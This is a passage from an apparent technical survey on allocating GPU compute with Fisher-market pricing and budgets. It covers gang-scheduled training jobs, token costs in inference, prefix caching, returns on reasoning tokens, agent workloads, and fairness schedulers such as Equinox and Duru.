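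Most jobs are too small for these departures from the model to matter. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) describes 7,399 jobs recorded over ten days in late 2024 on a Princeton cluster with 319 GPUs, and 95 per cent of them requested one GPU. But large jobs use most of the chip time. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) cites an older trace from a language-model cluster in which pre-training made up 3.2 per cent of jobs and used 94 per cent of GPU resources. The teams with most of the credits in a market may therefore be the ones whose jobs fit the model worst.

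### A market with no equilibrium

Suppose two teams hold 100 credits each, and each needs all 64 chips of a cluster for the same hour. Both teams want the chips at any total price up to 100 credits, and neither can afford them above that. No price leads exactly one team to buy, so the market has no equilibrium. *Competitive Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods and Generic Budgets* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2017) gives the same example with a single indivisible item.

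Selling the chips one by one doesn't help. At 2 credits a chip, each team can afford 50, which are worth no more to it than none. An outcome in which each team buys 32 useless chips would satisfy the formal definition, but no work would get done. If teams buy only what they can use, the chips go unsold at a positive price.

The failure is less severe when the cluster is large compared with each job. Suppose a cluster has ten 64-chip blocks, and three teams with equal budgets can each use any number of them. As the price rises, all three teams give up a block at once, so total demand drops from twelve blocks to nine and one block stays idle. If the budgets differ slightly, the teams normally give up blocks at different prices, so demand falls one block at a time and they buy exactly ten at some price. Equal budgets, which make the allocation envy-free when chips are divisible, make a market-clearing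 price hardest to find when chips come in blocks.

### Turns, lotteries and slightly unequal budgets

The two teams could take turns. A job that gets all 64 chips for half of the time does half as much work, so a team can buy any share of the cluster by buying time instead of chips. However, switching between jobs uses up some chip time. In *Fast and Fair Training for Deep Learning in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, Mo, Xu and Lau (2025) measured a saved state of 107 gigabytes for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In their worked example, moving that job takes two minutes, which is about 3 per cent of a one-hour turn but all of a two-minute turn. They calculate that a long job can lose nearly 40 per cent of its training time if short jobs keep displacing it.

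Taking turns also fails to restore the equilibrium if both teams want the same hour more than any other, because the block of chips in that hour is again a single item that they compete for with equal budgets.

A market can sell lottery chances, with each team spending 100 credits on a one-half probability of getting the whole block. Neither team envies the other before the draw, but afterwards one team has everything. *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) points out that with one item and two users, there may be no outcome free of envy after the fact. Repeating the lottery evens out the teams' shares slowly. Over ten draws, a team still has about a 5 per cent chance of winning two or fewer.

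The third repair is to make the budgets slightly unequal. If one team has 101 credits and the other has 100, only the richer team can buy the block at a price above 100 and up to 101. This breaks the tie, but the gap in outcomes can be much larger than the gap in budgets. With three blocks for sale at 50.2 credits each, the team with 101 credits gets two and the team with 100 gets one.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that this repair always works for two users if their budgets are nearly equal and each user's value for a set of items is the sum of the items' separate values. A gang job's values do not add up this way, because 63 of its 64 chips are worth nothing without the last one. For such preferences they report a counterexample with only two users and five items. Counterexamples may be rare, since *Competitive Equilibrium with Generic Budgets* (2019) found none in a computer search of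 small two-user markets or in real division problems from the website Spliddit, though real clusters have many more users and goods.

*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2011), which studies how to assign students to courses, covers any number of users and any form of preferences by also letting the market clear only approximately. It proves that prices exist at which total demand is close to supply. The possible gap between them grows with the number of different goods but not with the number of users. In a large market, users have little reason to lie about their preferences.

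A lecture hall can usually fit two extra students, but a cluster can't run jobs on more chips than it has. An operator would have to keep some chips in reserve or turn away a job whose user had already paid. Rerunning the market every hour makes the problem worse, since *Dynamic Combinatorial Assignment* finds that the errors compound quickly. It proposes randomizing budgets so that the market clears exactly on average.

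Budish's fairness guarantee is also weak for gang jobs. Roughly, it ensures that if one user envies another, removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. It holds even when one team gets all 64 chips in the cluster and the other gets none, because removing one chip would leave 63, which are useless to the team with none.

Gang scheduling therefore breaks existence, and each repair gives up something else: chip time, equality after the draw, or exact clearing.

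### What an extra chip adds

Above its minimum size, a job usually speeds up less than in proportion to its chips. Amdahl's law gives the simplest reason. If a fraction $f$ of a job's running time on one chip does not shrink when chips are added, the speed-up on $n$ chips is

$$S(n) = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/n}.$$

When $f$ is 5 per cent, the job runs 12.5 times as fast on 32 chips as on one, and 15.4 times as fast on 64. No number of chips can make it more than 20 times as fast.

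Communication adds overhead that can grow with $n$. Raffi and colleagues measured it on systems from single servers to four European supercomputers, using up to 2,400 GPUs. They kept the work per chip constant as jobs grew, so the losses come mainly from communication and not from Amdahl's fixed fraction. In the simplest method, every chip holds the whole model and exchanges results with all the others. On the supercomputers, this method lost 10 to 30 per cent of its efficiency with each doubling of GPUs, and in some cases its efficiency fell below half at 64 GPUs. Methods that keep most of the traffic within small groups of chips typically stayed above 80 to 95 per cent efficiency, although some fell to about 75 per cent on the JUPITER machine in Germany.

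These efficiencies compare each run with the smallest run of its kind. For the largest models, the smallest run already used 256 GPUs or more, so the figures leave out the efficiency lost in scaling up to that size. The benchmark also replaces the arithmetic with timed waits. Real training software took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark on one eight-GPU server, so communication probably takes a smaller share of a real job than of the simulated one.

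With diminishing returns, the market still has an equilibrium, the equilibrium is still Pareto efficient, and each team still does at least as well as with a fixed slice. The Eisenberg–Gale program still finds an equilibrium if each doubling of chips lowers efficiency by the same percentage. A job that loses 20 per cent per doubling does 1.6 times as much work on twice the chips in every hour, and the operator can restate its output as in the one-good case. The operator can't do this for a job that follows Amdahl's law and adds up work over several hours, because its loss per doubling keeps growing. The program then gives only Garg and colleagues' guarantee of one half, and finding a true equilibrium may be hard.

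A training job's minimum size is a bigger problem for the market than the curve above that size. In one of the set-ups that Raffi and colleagues tested, a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes 32 GPUs. With 31, the job makes no progress, so the market can again have no equilibrium.

Time-sharing smooths out this kind of step. A job that runs on 32 GPUs for a quarter of the time uses eight on average and does about a quarter of the work, so its output rises in a straight line as its average allocation goes from zero to 32 chips. This works if pauses are short compared with turns, if it doesn't matter which hours a job gets, and if the jobs fit together on the cluster. If two jobs each need 40 of a cluster's 64 chips, there are enough chip-hours for each to run 80 per cent of the time, but only one can run at once, so each gets half of the time. A market in average chip-hours would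 therefore sell more than the cluster can deliver.

Small jobs can fill the 24 chips left over. Zhou and Wu prove that, if jobs ask for GPUs in convenient numbers and there are enough one-GPU jobs to fill gaps, a scheduler that moves running jobs can leave at most two more servers partly filled than necessary. Inconvenient requests, for 3, 5, 6 or 7 GPUs in a server, made up less than half a per cent of the total in both of the production traces they examined. But on Alibaba's cluster, 40 per cent of tasks are business-critical and can't be moved.

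The proof that an equilibrium is Pareto efficient assumes that a team's output depends only on its own bundle. But jobs on a shared network slow each other down, and a team paying by the chip-hour isn't charged for the slowdowns it causes. On JUPITER, traffic from other jobs slowed 224-GPU jobs by about 15 per cent on average when their servers were spread across the network, and by about 5 per cent when the scheduler kept the servers in groups of four per switch. On Italy's Leonardo, one kind of thousand-GPU job had average slowdowns of up to 65 per cent when the scheduler scattered it widely.

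### Old chips for new

The market's gains over a fixed split come from differences in how many old chips each team would trade for a new one. Mo and colleagues trained four models on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the newer A10, and found speed-ups of 1.6 to 2.71 times across the models. Older measurements show a wider range. Sultana, Pakka and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Heterogeneity-Aware and Utilization-Enhanced Scheduling for Deep Learning Clusters*, repeat figures showing that moving from Nvidia's K80 to its V100 made an image model nearly 10 times as fast and a game-playing model only twice as fast.

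These figures can be used in the earlier two-team market, with 100 hours on each kind of chip and 100 credits per team. If new chips are 1.6 times as fast as old ones for Team A and 2.71 times as fast for Team B, Team B does 220 units of work in equilibrium, 19 per cent more than the 185.5 it would do under an equal split. Team A does 130 units either way. With the K80 and V100 figures, Team B's gain would be 36 per cent. Chaudhary, Ramjee and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing efficiency and fairness in heterogeneous GPU clusters for deep learning*, built a scheduler around such trades, giving users an incentive to move to older GPUs.

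The market needs exchange rates between chips to differ across jobs, but problems arise when those rates change or when a job can't mix chips. Alibaba's XPU-A has 37 per cent more arithmetic capacity on paper than Nvidia's H20, but it first ran generative models at only 80 per cent of the H20's speed. After engineers rewrote key software routines, it matched the H20 on the language models they tested, and high-priority jobs requested 2.5 times as many XPU-As. These tests measured serving rather than training, but training software goes through similar tuning. An operator that keeps using an old exchange rate computes the wrong prices. The result is still an equilibrium for the stated rates, but it may not be efficient for the true ones.

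Chip-hours in one job are also not always interchangeable. In the model of Sultana and colleagues, a job that uses both kinds of chip runs them all at the speed of the slower kind, because its parts must stay synchronized. A team with many small jobs can avoid this by running each job on one kind of chip, but a team with one large job can't. The large job's team then has preferences between bundles that violate the assumption that guarantees an equilibrium.

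On Alibaba's cluster, over 99 per cent of jobs specify a particular GPU model, compared with 6 per cent in an earlier study. Li and colleagues think users match chips to their work to control costs. If users won't switch models at any price, each kind of chip becomes a separate market in which budgets alone set the shares. If their requests are partly habit, a price difference could lead some of them to switch. We can't tell from the trace which is true.

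### Deadlines and unfinished jobs

Demand for training bunches up at certain times. *DeepShare* (2026) reports that during one week on a 219-GPU university cluster, users submitted most of their jobs between 10:00 and 12:00 and between 14:00 and 18:00. Groups used up their monthly quotas in bursts, and average use of the GPUs' computing capacity was just under 20 per cent. A Fisher market can handle uneven demand by selling each hour as a separate good, but this requires more computation and more planning by the teams.

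A job that is worth nothing until it finishes is a harder case. Suppose two jobs each need the whole cluster for five hours. If both teams value every chip-hour equally, an even split of each hour is an equilibrium, and both jobs finish after ten hours. Running one job after the other would finish the first after five hours and the second after ten, as before, so one team would gain and neither would lose. The equilibrium is Pareto efficient in chip-hours but not in finishing times.

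Schedulers for training jobs therefore often measure finishing times directly. *THEMIS* (Mahajan, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early rule of this kind, which compares a job's finishing time in the shared cluster with the time it would take on its own equal slice. Both schedules in the example satisfy the rule, since each job would need ten hours on half of the cluster. The rule is a form of the sharing incentive, and it doesn't identify the better schedule by itself.

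A hard deadline can mean that no equilibrium exists. If both jobs are worthless unless they finish within five hours, the teams are again like two buyers with equal budgets bidding for one item. Taking turns, which works well for jobs that need many chips, is the worst option here because it leaves both jobs half done at the deadline. A lottery or unequal budgets would at least let one of them finish.

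It is unclear how often training is all-or-nothing in this sense. On a cluster used for developing language models, *SAKURAONE* (2026) found that jobs that users cancelled took up most of the GPU time, while failed jobs took 0.3 per cent. One reason users cancel jobs is that nobody knows the best number of training steps in advance, so developers plan long runs and stop them when they have seen enough. Such a run produces something useful well before its planned end.

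Saving progress also limits the loss when a job stops early. Alibaba's scheduler measures the loss from an interruption as the number of GPUs multiplied by the time since the job last saved its state. A 512-GPU job interrupted 40 minutes after its last save loses about 341 GPU-hours. The scheduler counts these losses when it chooses which jobs to interrupt, and it keeps low-priority jobs away from servers that high-priority ones are likely to reclaim. Together, these practices cut the completion time of low-priority jobs by 24 per cent. A market could charge the loss to a team whose purchase interrupts a running job.

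### How well users know what they need

A team can choose its best bundle only if it knows what its jobs need, and users predict even running times badly. On the Princeton cluster, users set a time limit for each job, and the scheduler ends any job that reaches it. Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about 20 per cent of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual running times. About 34 per cent of jobs reached their limit. These jobs ran for exactly the time requested, so they were presumably counted as misjudged and left out of the 20 per cent. Some users had not misjudged the time, since users often let a job that saves its progress run until the scheduler ends it.

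The habit of padding, or requesting more time than a job needs, predates AI. *SafeWall* (2026) covers 540,503 jobs that ran on the Theta supercomputer between 2017 and 2023, and the median job used about 36.5 per cent of the time its user had requested. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (2026) attributes padding to users' wish to avoid failures. When a job needs all its chips at once, padding makes the scheduler look for a longer free slot than necessary. Median waits at Princeton were nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, though the need for several free GPUs explains part of that gap.

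A market can charge for requested time or for time used. If it charges for requested time, a user who pads requests as much as the median Theta user pays 2.7 times as much as necessary, and so has a reason to stop padding. If it charges for time used, padding adds nothing to the charge. Neither method helps a user who doesn't know how long the job will take. Some jobs also change speed partway through, a problem that *Shockwave* was designed to solve.

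Users also misjudge how many chips they need. Half of the Princeton jobs used less than 5 per cent of their GPU's computing units on average, while the queue was long. Jobs that never used their GPUs at all took up 2.8 per cent of the reserved time, mostly in runs longer than eight hours.

An equilibrium still exists when teams make mistaken requests, because prices can clear any demand of the right form. But the efficiency and fairness guarantees then hold only for what teams believe about their jobs. Mistakes do the most damage when a job is worth nothing until it finishes. A team that sets aside enough credits for an expected 10-hour run gets nothing of value if the run takes 25 hours, unless it can save its progress and wait for its next budget.

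## Measurements: how inference and agent workloads depart from the model

Serving a finished model looks like a better fit for a Fisher market than training one. A request usually needs a few chips for seconds or minutes, and a team can buy almost any number of tokens, so the market seldom has to sell compute in large, all-or-nothing blocks. But the market also assumes that all units of a good are identical. Tokens differ a lot in how much compute they take to process, and that amount can depend on what other users are doing.

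### What a token costs

The chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast it can read a request's input, a phase called prefill. Writing the output, called decode, is limited by memory speed, because each step has to fetch the model and the stored results for all earlier tokens from memory. In *Equinox* (2025), Wei, Zhang and colleagues replayed chatbot conversations on an Nvidia A100 GPU, and decode took more than 90 per cent of the total time.

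An output token also takes more chip time when the model's context, the text it has to take into account, is longer. In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 32 requests at once on eight-GPU servers and raised the context of each from 3,840 tokens to 122,880. Each output step took 2.7 to 3.8 times as long with two of the models, but only 1.1 times as long with a third, which compresses its stored results. An exchange rate between long and short requests therefore holds for one model at most.

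Servers process many requests in a batch, so the requests share the time spent fetching the model. When Lee and colleagues divided the same total text among 384 requests instead of 8, each step took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long but produced 48 times as many tokens. Chip time per output token fell by a factor of roughly 15 to 32.

The largest differences can come from the prefix cache. A server can keep the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so a later request that begins with the same text can skip that step. Suppose an agent calls a model 50 times and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The server processes 100,000 tokens in total if it keeps the cache between calls, and 2.55 million if it discards the cache after every call.

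Yao and Zhou (2026) note in *Efficiency and Cost Alignment in Batched LLM Serving via Resource-Fair Scheduling* that some providers charge separate rates for input, output and cached input tokens. Treating these as three goods captures part of the variation but leaves out context length and batch size. Buyers of cached tokens may also have no control over whether the text is still in the cache.

### How users change each other's costs

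Requests in a batch advance together, so a long one can hold up a short one. Yao and Zhou assume that the longest request in a batch sets the cost of each step, while the provider's revenue is summed over tokens. They propose a scheduler that caps the gap in progress between requests in a batch, which limits the extra cost of mixing them. The scheduler achieves at least three quarters of the best throughput possible under the cap.

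Their cost assumption is a simplification. When Lee and colleagues raised the number of requests from 8 to 384 and cut the contexts from 122,880 tokens to 2,560, the steps still got slower. Short requests are harmed, though. When half the jobs had contexts of 16,000 tokens and half had 176,000, the short ones lost 19 to 24 per cent more time than the long ones, relative to the time each would have taken alone.

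The cache can also hurt other users, because stored results take up GPU memory while an agent waits for a tool to finish. Lee and colleagues used records of 100 coding agents to compare a server that kept these results with one that took requests in order of arrival. Keeping them cut the median agent's delay from 1.4 to 1.0 times what it would have been with an equal share of the server, but raised the 99th-percentile delay from 6.6 to 10.7 times. With 100 agents, the 99th-percentile figure depends on the one or two slowest, but the mechanism is clear, since an agent can't start if idle agents' results fill the memory.

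One user can also reduce the compute another user's requests need. Suppose Teams A and B both send prompts that contain the same 20,000-token manual. Team B puts the manual first, but Team A puts a line with the current time before it, so the prompts differ from the start and the server can't reuse work from one for the other. If Team A moved the time to the end, the server could often skip processing the manual for Team B. But Team A sends only one request an hour, too few to benefit from its own cache, so the market gives it no reason to make the change.

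When one team's prompts slow another team's work in a shared batch, the proof that an equilibrium is Pareto efficient fails, as it does with slowdowns on a shared network. The proof requires any improvement for a user to cost more than that user's budget. But Team B could do more work with the same chip time if Team A changed its prompt, at no extra cost to Team B at market prices. The sharing incentive fails for a similar reason. A team can still afford its proportional slice of the cluster, but a second of chip time in a shared batch may do less for it than a second on its own chips.

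Economists' usual remedy is a tax equal to the harm that a purchase does to others. Datar and Merluzzi (2025), in *Balancing Costs and Utilities in Future Networks via Market Equilibrium with Externalities*, build one into a Fisher market for network and computing capacity with a limit on energy use or carbon emissions. With a single limit, the price of good $j$ becomes

$$p_j = \gamma_j + \mu \, \frac{\partial e}{\partial X_j},$$

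where $\gamma_j$ is the part of the price due to scarce capacity, $X_j$ is everyone's total use of the good, $e$ is the energy that total use consumes, and $\mu$ is the price of the energy limit. If utilities are homogeneous of degree one and $e$ is convex and increasing, the Eisenberg–Gale program with the energy limit added still finds the equilibrium.

A tax like this could charge for stored text, since the memory in use rises with everyone's purchases. It fits batching less well, because the delay depends on which requests run together as well as how many there are. It also can't pay Team A to reorder its prompt, because $e$ has to rise with use but a shared cache lowers costs.

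### What extra tokens add

Many models now write intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a user can often buy a better answer with more tokens. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, fixed the number of reasoning tokens that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, used on questions from six benchmarks. They fitted the share of correct answers after $\ell$ reasoning tokens with the curve

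$$a(\ell) = D + A\left(1 - e^{-b\ell}\right).$$

$D$ is the accuracy without reasoning, $A$ is the most that reasoning can add, and $b$ sets how quickly accuracy rises with reasoning tokens. Half of the possible gain arrives after $(\ln 2)/b$ tokens. Using the paper's estimates of $b$, that is about 4 tokens for school science questions, 220 for school mathematics and 4,400 for competition mathematics. Each extra token adds less than the one before, as the theory of Fisher markets assumes.

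Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, found a threshold instead. They gave the same model 1,319 school mathematics problems, with one token limit for the reasoning and the answer together. At 256 tokens, the model got 18 per cent right with reasoning and 87.5 per cent without it. Reasoning drew level only at a limit of 2,048, when it used about five times as many tokens. If $F(b)$ is the share of problems on which the model finishes within $b$ tokens, accuracy is

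$$\alpha_c F(b) + \alpha_t \left(1 - F(b)\right),$$

where $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of finished attempts and $\alpha_t$ that of unfinished ones. At 512 tokens, the model finished 37.4 per cent of the problems and got 99.0 per cent of those right, but only 31.8 per cent of the rest, which gives the measured 56.9 per cent.

The two studies differ mainly in what happens when the tokens run out. Ozbas and Bastopcu's server stops the reasoning at a set length and then takes an answer, whereas a limit shared by the reasoning and the answer can cut the model off before it answers. Part of the waste is therefore avoidable. On 500 harder problems, Nie and colleagues reached 74.0 per cent accuracy by passing unfinished reasoning to a separate answering step, compared with 71.0 per cent under a shared limit of 4,096 tokens.

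Agents work on a much larger scale. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models up to 30 million tokens per attempt. The table shows what the models gained beyond evaluators' typical budgets. The last column compares one long run with ten runs that split the same total budget and count as a success if any of them succeeds.

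| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | 19 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | 3 |
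| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | 28 |

Returns vary widely between kinds of work. On FrontierMath, each tenfold increase still adds about 12 points, though the study used only 12 tasks from that benchmark. On HealthBench, a longer run adds almost nothing. These curves can't fall, because the study credits a run from its first correct answer even if the model later changes its answer. When the researchers scored runs by their first or last answer, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. A user who can't recognise the right answer would gain less than the table suggests.

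### One task or many

The accuracy that Nie and colleagues measured rises gradually with the budget because questions have different thresholds, although a single question may have a sharp one. A user who divides a budget among many tasks benefits from the same smoothing.

Suppose a team has 40 tasks that each need 1 million tokens and are worth nothing unfinished. If it buys 25.5 million tokens, it finishes 25 tasks and wastes 2 per cent of its purchase. A team with one task that needs 30 million tokens gets nothing from the same purchase. If the first team's tasks need different amounts, it starts with those that need the fewest tokens. Each further result then takes at least as many tokens as the last, so the team's output has diminishing returns, apart from a small jump as each task finishes.

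Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, turn this into a rule for sharing one pool of tokens among many questions. They assume that a question's value is zero up to a threshold, then rises steeply, flattens, and eventually falls. Every token in the pool has the same price. Each question gets tokens until the next token would add no more value than its price, but gets none if its total value would be less than the cost of its tokens. The method raises the price until the allotments fit the pool.

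In one test, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answered 500 questions of mixed difficulty with an average of 256 tokens each. It got 3.0 per cent right when the tokens were split equally and 14.6 per cent right under the pricing rule. Taking the questions with the shortest predicted solutions first did nearly as well, at 14.2 per cent. With an average of 2,048 tokens, the gap between the equal split and the pricing rule shrank to about one point, because even an equal split put most of the questions that the model could solve past their thresholds.

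The user has to guess the thresholds before using the tokens. An allocation based on the true solution lengths would have got 19.0 per cent right in the 256-token test. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Brown, Muppidi and Shahout (2026) trained small predictors on a model's internal states and on the text of the questions. On school mathematics, uneven budgets based on these predictions raised accuracy by up to 7.9 percentage points over equal budgets with the same total number of tokens. This was more than half the gain that perfect predictions would have given.

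Thresholds remain a problem for users whose tasks are large compared with their budgets. In McFadyen and colleagues' study, ten short runs beat one long run on HealthBench once the total budget passed about 23,000 tokens. On FrontierMath the threshold was 9 to 10 million tokens, or nearly a million per run. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. Agents that work on one hard problem for days may therefore come to resemble training runs.

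### When diminishing returns change the allocation

The shape of a team's returns matters when the team can move credits between goods, periods or tasks, but it doesn't affect the team's share of a single good sold once.

Suppose a cluster sells 100 million tokens by day and 100 million by night, and Teams G and H have 100 credits each. Team H's customers are mostly awake by day, so a daytime token is worth twice as much to it as a night one. Team G runs experiments and values both equally. If Team G's returns don't diminish, a million tokens cost 1 credit in either period, and Team G can buy all the night tokens while Team H buys all the daytime ones. Team H then does 200 units of work, compared with 150 from an equal split, and Team G does the same amount either way.

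If Team G's work in each period instead grows with the square root of its tokens, its first tokens in each period are the most useful, and it no longer works only at night. The price of a million daytime tokens rises to 1.33 credits and that of a million night tokens falls to 0.67. Team G buys 25 million by day and 100 million by night and does 6 per cent more work than with an equal split. Team H buys the other 75 million daytime tokens and is back at 150 units. The whole gain from trade therefore moves from Team H to Team G.

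A team can use Ozbas and Bastopcu's fitted curves to decide how to divide its tokens between school and competition mathematics, but if all tokens have one price, the curves don't affect how many tokens it can buy.

### Delay

Tokens that arrive in a second and tokens that arrive tomorrow are different goods to a customer waiting for an answer. Cloud providers already sell them separately. Lee and colleagues list "priority" tiers with faster service, standard tiers whose speed varies with load, and cheaper "flex" and "batch" tiers for work that can wait. A Fisher market can also treat them as separate goods, as it can with hours on different days.

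The difficulty is that everyone's purchases together determine the delay. Ozbas and Bastopcu model a server that handles one request at a time in order of arrival. If requests arrive at random at an average rate $r$ and take a time $S$ to serve, the average wait in the queue is

$$\frac{r \, E[S^2]}{2\left(1 - r\,E[S]\right)},$$

where $E$ denotes an average. The wait rises steeply as $r E[S]$, the share of time the server is busy, approaches 1. With one request every ten seconds and the speeds they measured, 100 reasoning tokens per request mean an average wait of about 0.1 seconds. With 500, the wait is nearly 6 seconds. Real servers batch requests, so the rise should be less sudden, but a user who buys more reasoning still slows everyone behind it, another cost that a price per token leaves out.

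Ozbas and Bastopcu then choose how many reasoning tokens each kind of question gets, treating a 10-point gain in average accuracy as worth 3 seconds of average delay. School mathematics gets about 340 tokens per question and competition mathematics gets none. In their fitted curve, the model solves no competition problems without reasoning, so a research group working only on such problems would get nothing useful from this server. In a Fisher market, the group could still spend its credits on reasoning tokens for those problems. An operator that wants to limit the delay can sell fewer fast tokens than the server could produce, but it has to decide how many.

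### Agents that find out what they need as they go

A chatbot question is usually a single request, but an agent sends anywhere from a few to several hundred over seconds or hours, each depending on the result of the last. For example, a failed test may lead to more reasoning and another attempt. According to Lee and colleagues, this makes an agent's remaining work hard to predict accurately.

An agent fixing a bug can't choose its best bundle at the start because it doesn't know whether the job will take 200,000 or 5 million tokens. Saved credits help, since the agent can buy a little at a time and stop when the next step no longer seems worth its price. But an unfinished task may be worth nothing, so the agent risks wasting its credits if they run out before the end.

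The ratio of input to output tokens also varies. Coding agents in one set of production records added 2.3 times as many new input tokens per output token as agents in another set. A fixed ratio may describe a simple chatbot well enough, but each kind of agent would need its own. Short delays also add up over a chain of dependent calls, so a scheduler that treats every request fairly can still delay some agents much more than others.

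### Equal tokens, unequal service

Several schedulers try to divide a language-model server fairly without prices, and their results show that token counts are a poor measure of service. The Virtual Token Counter (VTC), which Ying Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, counts the input and output tokens processed for each client and next serves the waiting client with the lowest total. If all tokens were alike, this would give waiting clients the same shares as a one-good market with equal budgets. Unlike a cap on requests per minute, VTC doesn't leave capacity idle while requests are waiting.

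Wei and colleagues gave clients equal total tokens, some as many short requests and others as a few long ones. Delay, throughput and GPU use all differed widely. Their scheduler, Equinox, keeps two counters for each client. For each request, the first rises by

$$\frac{\text{input tokens} + 4 \times \text{output tokens}}{1 + 0.1 \times (\text{waiting time} + \text{running time})},$$

multiplied by the client's priority weight. A client that waits longer is therefore charged less. The second counter adds the request's estimated throughput multiplied by the share of the GPU it keeps busy. The scheduler serves the client with the lowest weighted sum of the two.

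A request's output length and running time are not known in advance, so Equinox predicts them. Its average error is 33 output tokens, compared with 80 for earlier methods. It achieved up to 1.3 times the throughput of VTC, up to 60 per cent less delay before the first token, and 13 per cent higher fairness. However, the operator chooses the weights on the two counters, so the result reflects the operator's view of how much a second of delay matters, which may differ from the clients'.

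DLPM, a 2025 scheduler by Shiyi Cao and colleagues, balances token counts but also considers which requests can reuse text stored in the prefix cache. This addresses a weakness of VTC that appeared when Lee and colleagues tested a VTC-based system on coding agents. Rotating between agents to keep their token counts level pushed stored text out of memory, so the server had to read it again, which slowed the other requests.

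Their own system, Duru, published in November 2026, measures service by time. An agent's slowdown is the time it spends waiting and running, divided by the time it would need alone. Because everything slows down when the server is busy, Duru divides this by the slowdown the agent would have under an equal split of capacity to get a normalised slowdown. For example, an agent that needs 10 minutes alone would need 40 if it shared a server equally with three others. If it takes 60, its normalised slowdown is 1.5. Duru estimates the time alone from measurements made in advance, so it doesn't need to predict what the agent will do next.

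Duru puts agents with the highest normalised slowdown first, both when it assigns requests to servers and when each server picks its next batch. If memory is full and a waiting agent's score has reached 1, Duru admits it anyway and later pauses other agents to make room. Lee and colleagues tested Duru on 15 combinations of three models, three sets of agent records and two kinds of GPU. It cut the 99th-percentile normalised slowdown by 44.4 per cent on average compared with a leading agent-aware system, with throughput between 91.8 and 127.4 per cent of that system's.

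Duru did worse in one of the 15 cases, in which long inputs slowed the requests running alongside them. Scheduling can't remove that interference, although it can shorten a queue. In a simulated replay of 48 hours of production traffic, 97.4 per cent of agents' tasks under Duru finished within five times the time they would take running alone, compared with 93.4 per cent under Nvidia's Dynamo framework. Duru used 76 GPUs on average, and Dynamo used 89.

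Duru has no budgets. It counts an agent and all the helpers it starts as one job, so an agent can't gain by creating helpers. But each separately started agent gets an equal claim, so a user who starts ten gets ten claims. A market that attaches the budget to the user avoids this and lets the user decide which of the ten matters most.

### What to sell instead of tokens

GPU time is the most obvious alternative. The method behind Duru could measure it, since it estimated how long 534 agent sessions would have taken if run alone, with an average error of about 2 per cent and a largest error of 4.2 per cent. The charge would reflect context length and the prompt processing that the cache saved, but wouldn't depend on which other users' requests shared the batch. Supply is harder to define because a server that batches requests delivers much more than one hour of "time alone" per hour, by an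 amount that depends on the mix of requests. The operator would have to forecast the supply and adjust prices when the forecast was wrong.

Charging for memory by how long it is held would give idle agents a reason to release it during long waits. Suppose it costs 1 credit to keep a million tokens of stored text for one second, and 2 credits to read 100,000 tokens again. An agent with 100,000 stored tokens would pay 1 credit to keep them through a 10-second wait, which is less than the cost of rereading. Keeping them through a 30-second wait would cost 3 credits, so the agent would release the memory and read the text again later. When agents pay only per token, they don't see this trade-off, and the system's retention rule determines whether the text is kept.

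The operator could also let customers with urgent work pay for priority, leaving the rest of the price per token unchanged. Moving one request forward delays others, so the price of priority should reflect that delay, as it does in auctions for serving order. Priority for a short request at a quiet time should then cost almost nothing.

An operator could sell all three, but at some point running the market would use more resources than it saved. Wu and Deng (2026) argue in *Computational Challenges in Token Economics* that no system can value tokens in fine detail, decide in real time and allocate optimally all at once. If prices for GPU time and memory changed every few minutes, a scheduler would still have to order individual requests, with only a fraction of a second to choose the next batch.

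## Experiments: schedulers that use prices or budgets

Several research groups have built schedulers that use prices or budgets and tested them on real chips or in simulation. The tests include complications that the theory leaves out, such as wrong forecasts and jobs that need whole chips. In most tests, though, the researchers wrote the programs that act as buyers and decided what each buyer's work was worth.

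### Processor cores under Amdahl's law

The Eisenberg–Gale program can't produce an equilibrium for users who divide a budget among several jobs that follow Amdahl's law. *Amdahl’s Law in the Datacenter Era* (Zahedi, Llull and Lee, 2018) presents a method that worked in practice for ordinary processor cores. It treats each server's cores as a separate good, because each job is already assigned to one server and can't use cores elsewhere. A user runs jobs on several servers and has a budget proportional to its agreed share of the data centre.

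Let $q_j$ be the share of the work of a user's job on server $j$ that extra cores can speed up, which is $1-f$ in the earlier formula for Amdahl's law, and let $s_j$ be the speed-up that the formula gives on $x_j$ cores. One more core adds about $q_j s_j^2/x_j^2$ to the speed-up. A user has its best bundle when its last credit adds the same amount of work on every server. A bid of $b_j$ credits at price $p_j$ buys $b_j/p_j$ cores, so for jobs that do equal work on one core this happens when

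$$b_j \propto s_j \sqrt{q_j \, p_j}.$$

The method is a variant of proportional response in which users divide their budgets by this rule in each round. If the bids stop changing, they are at an equilibrium, but they aren't guaranteed to stop. In the tests they did stop, often within ten rounds, and the whole calculation took about 12 milliseconds.

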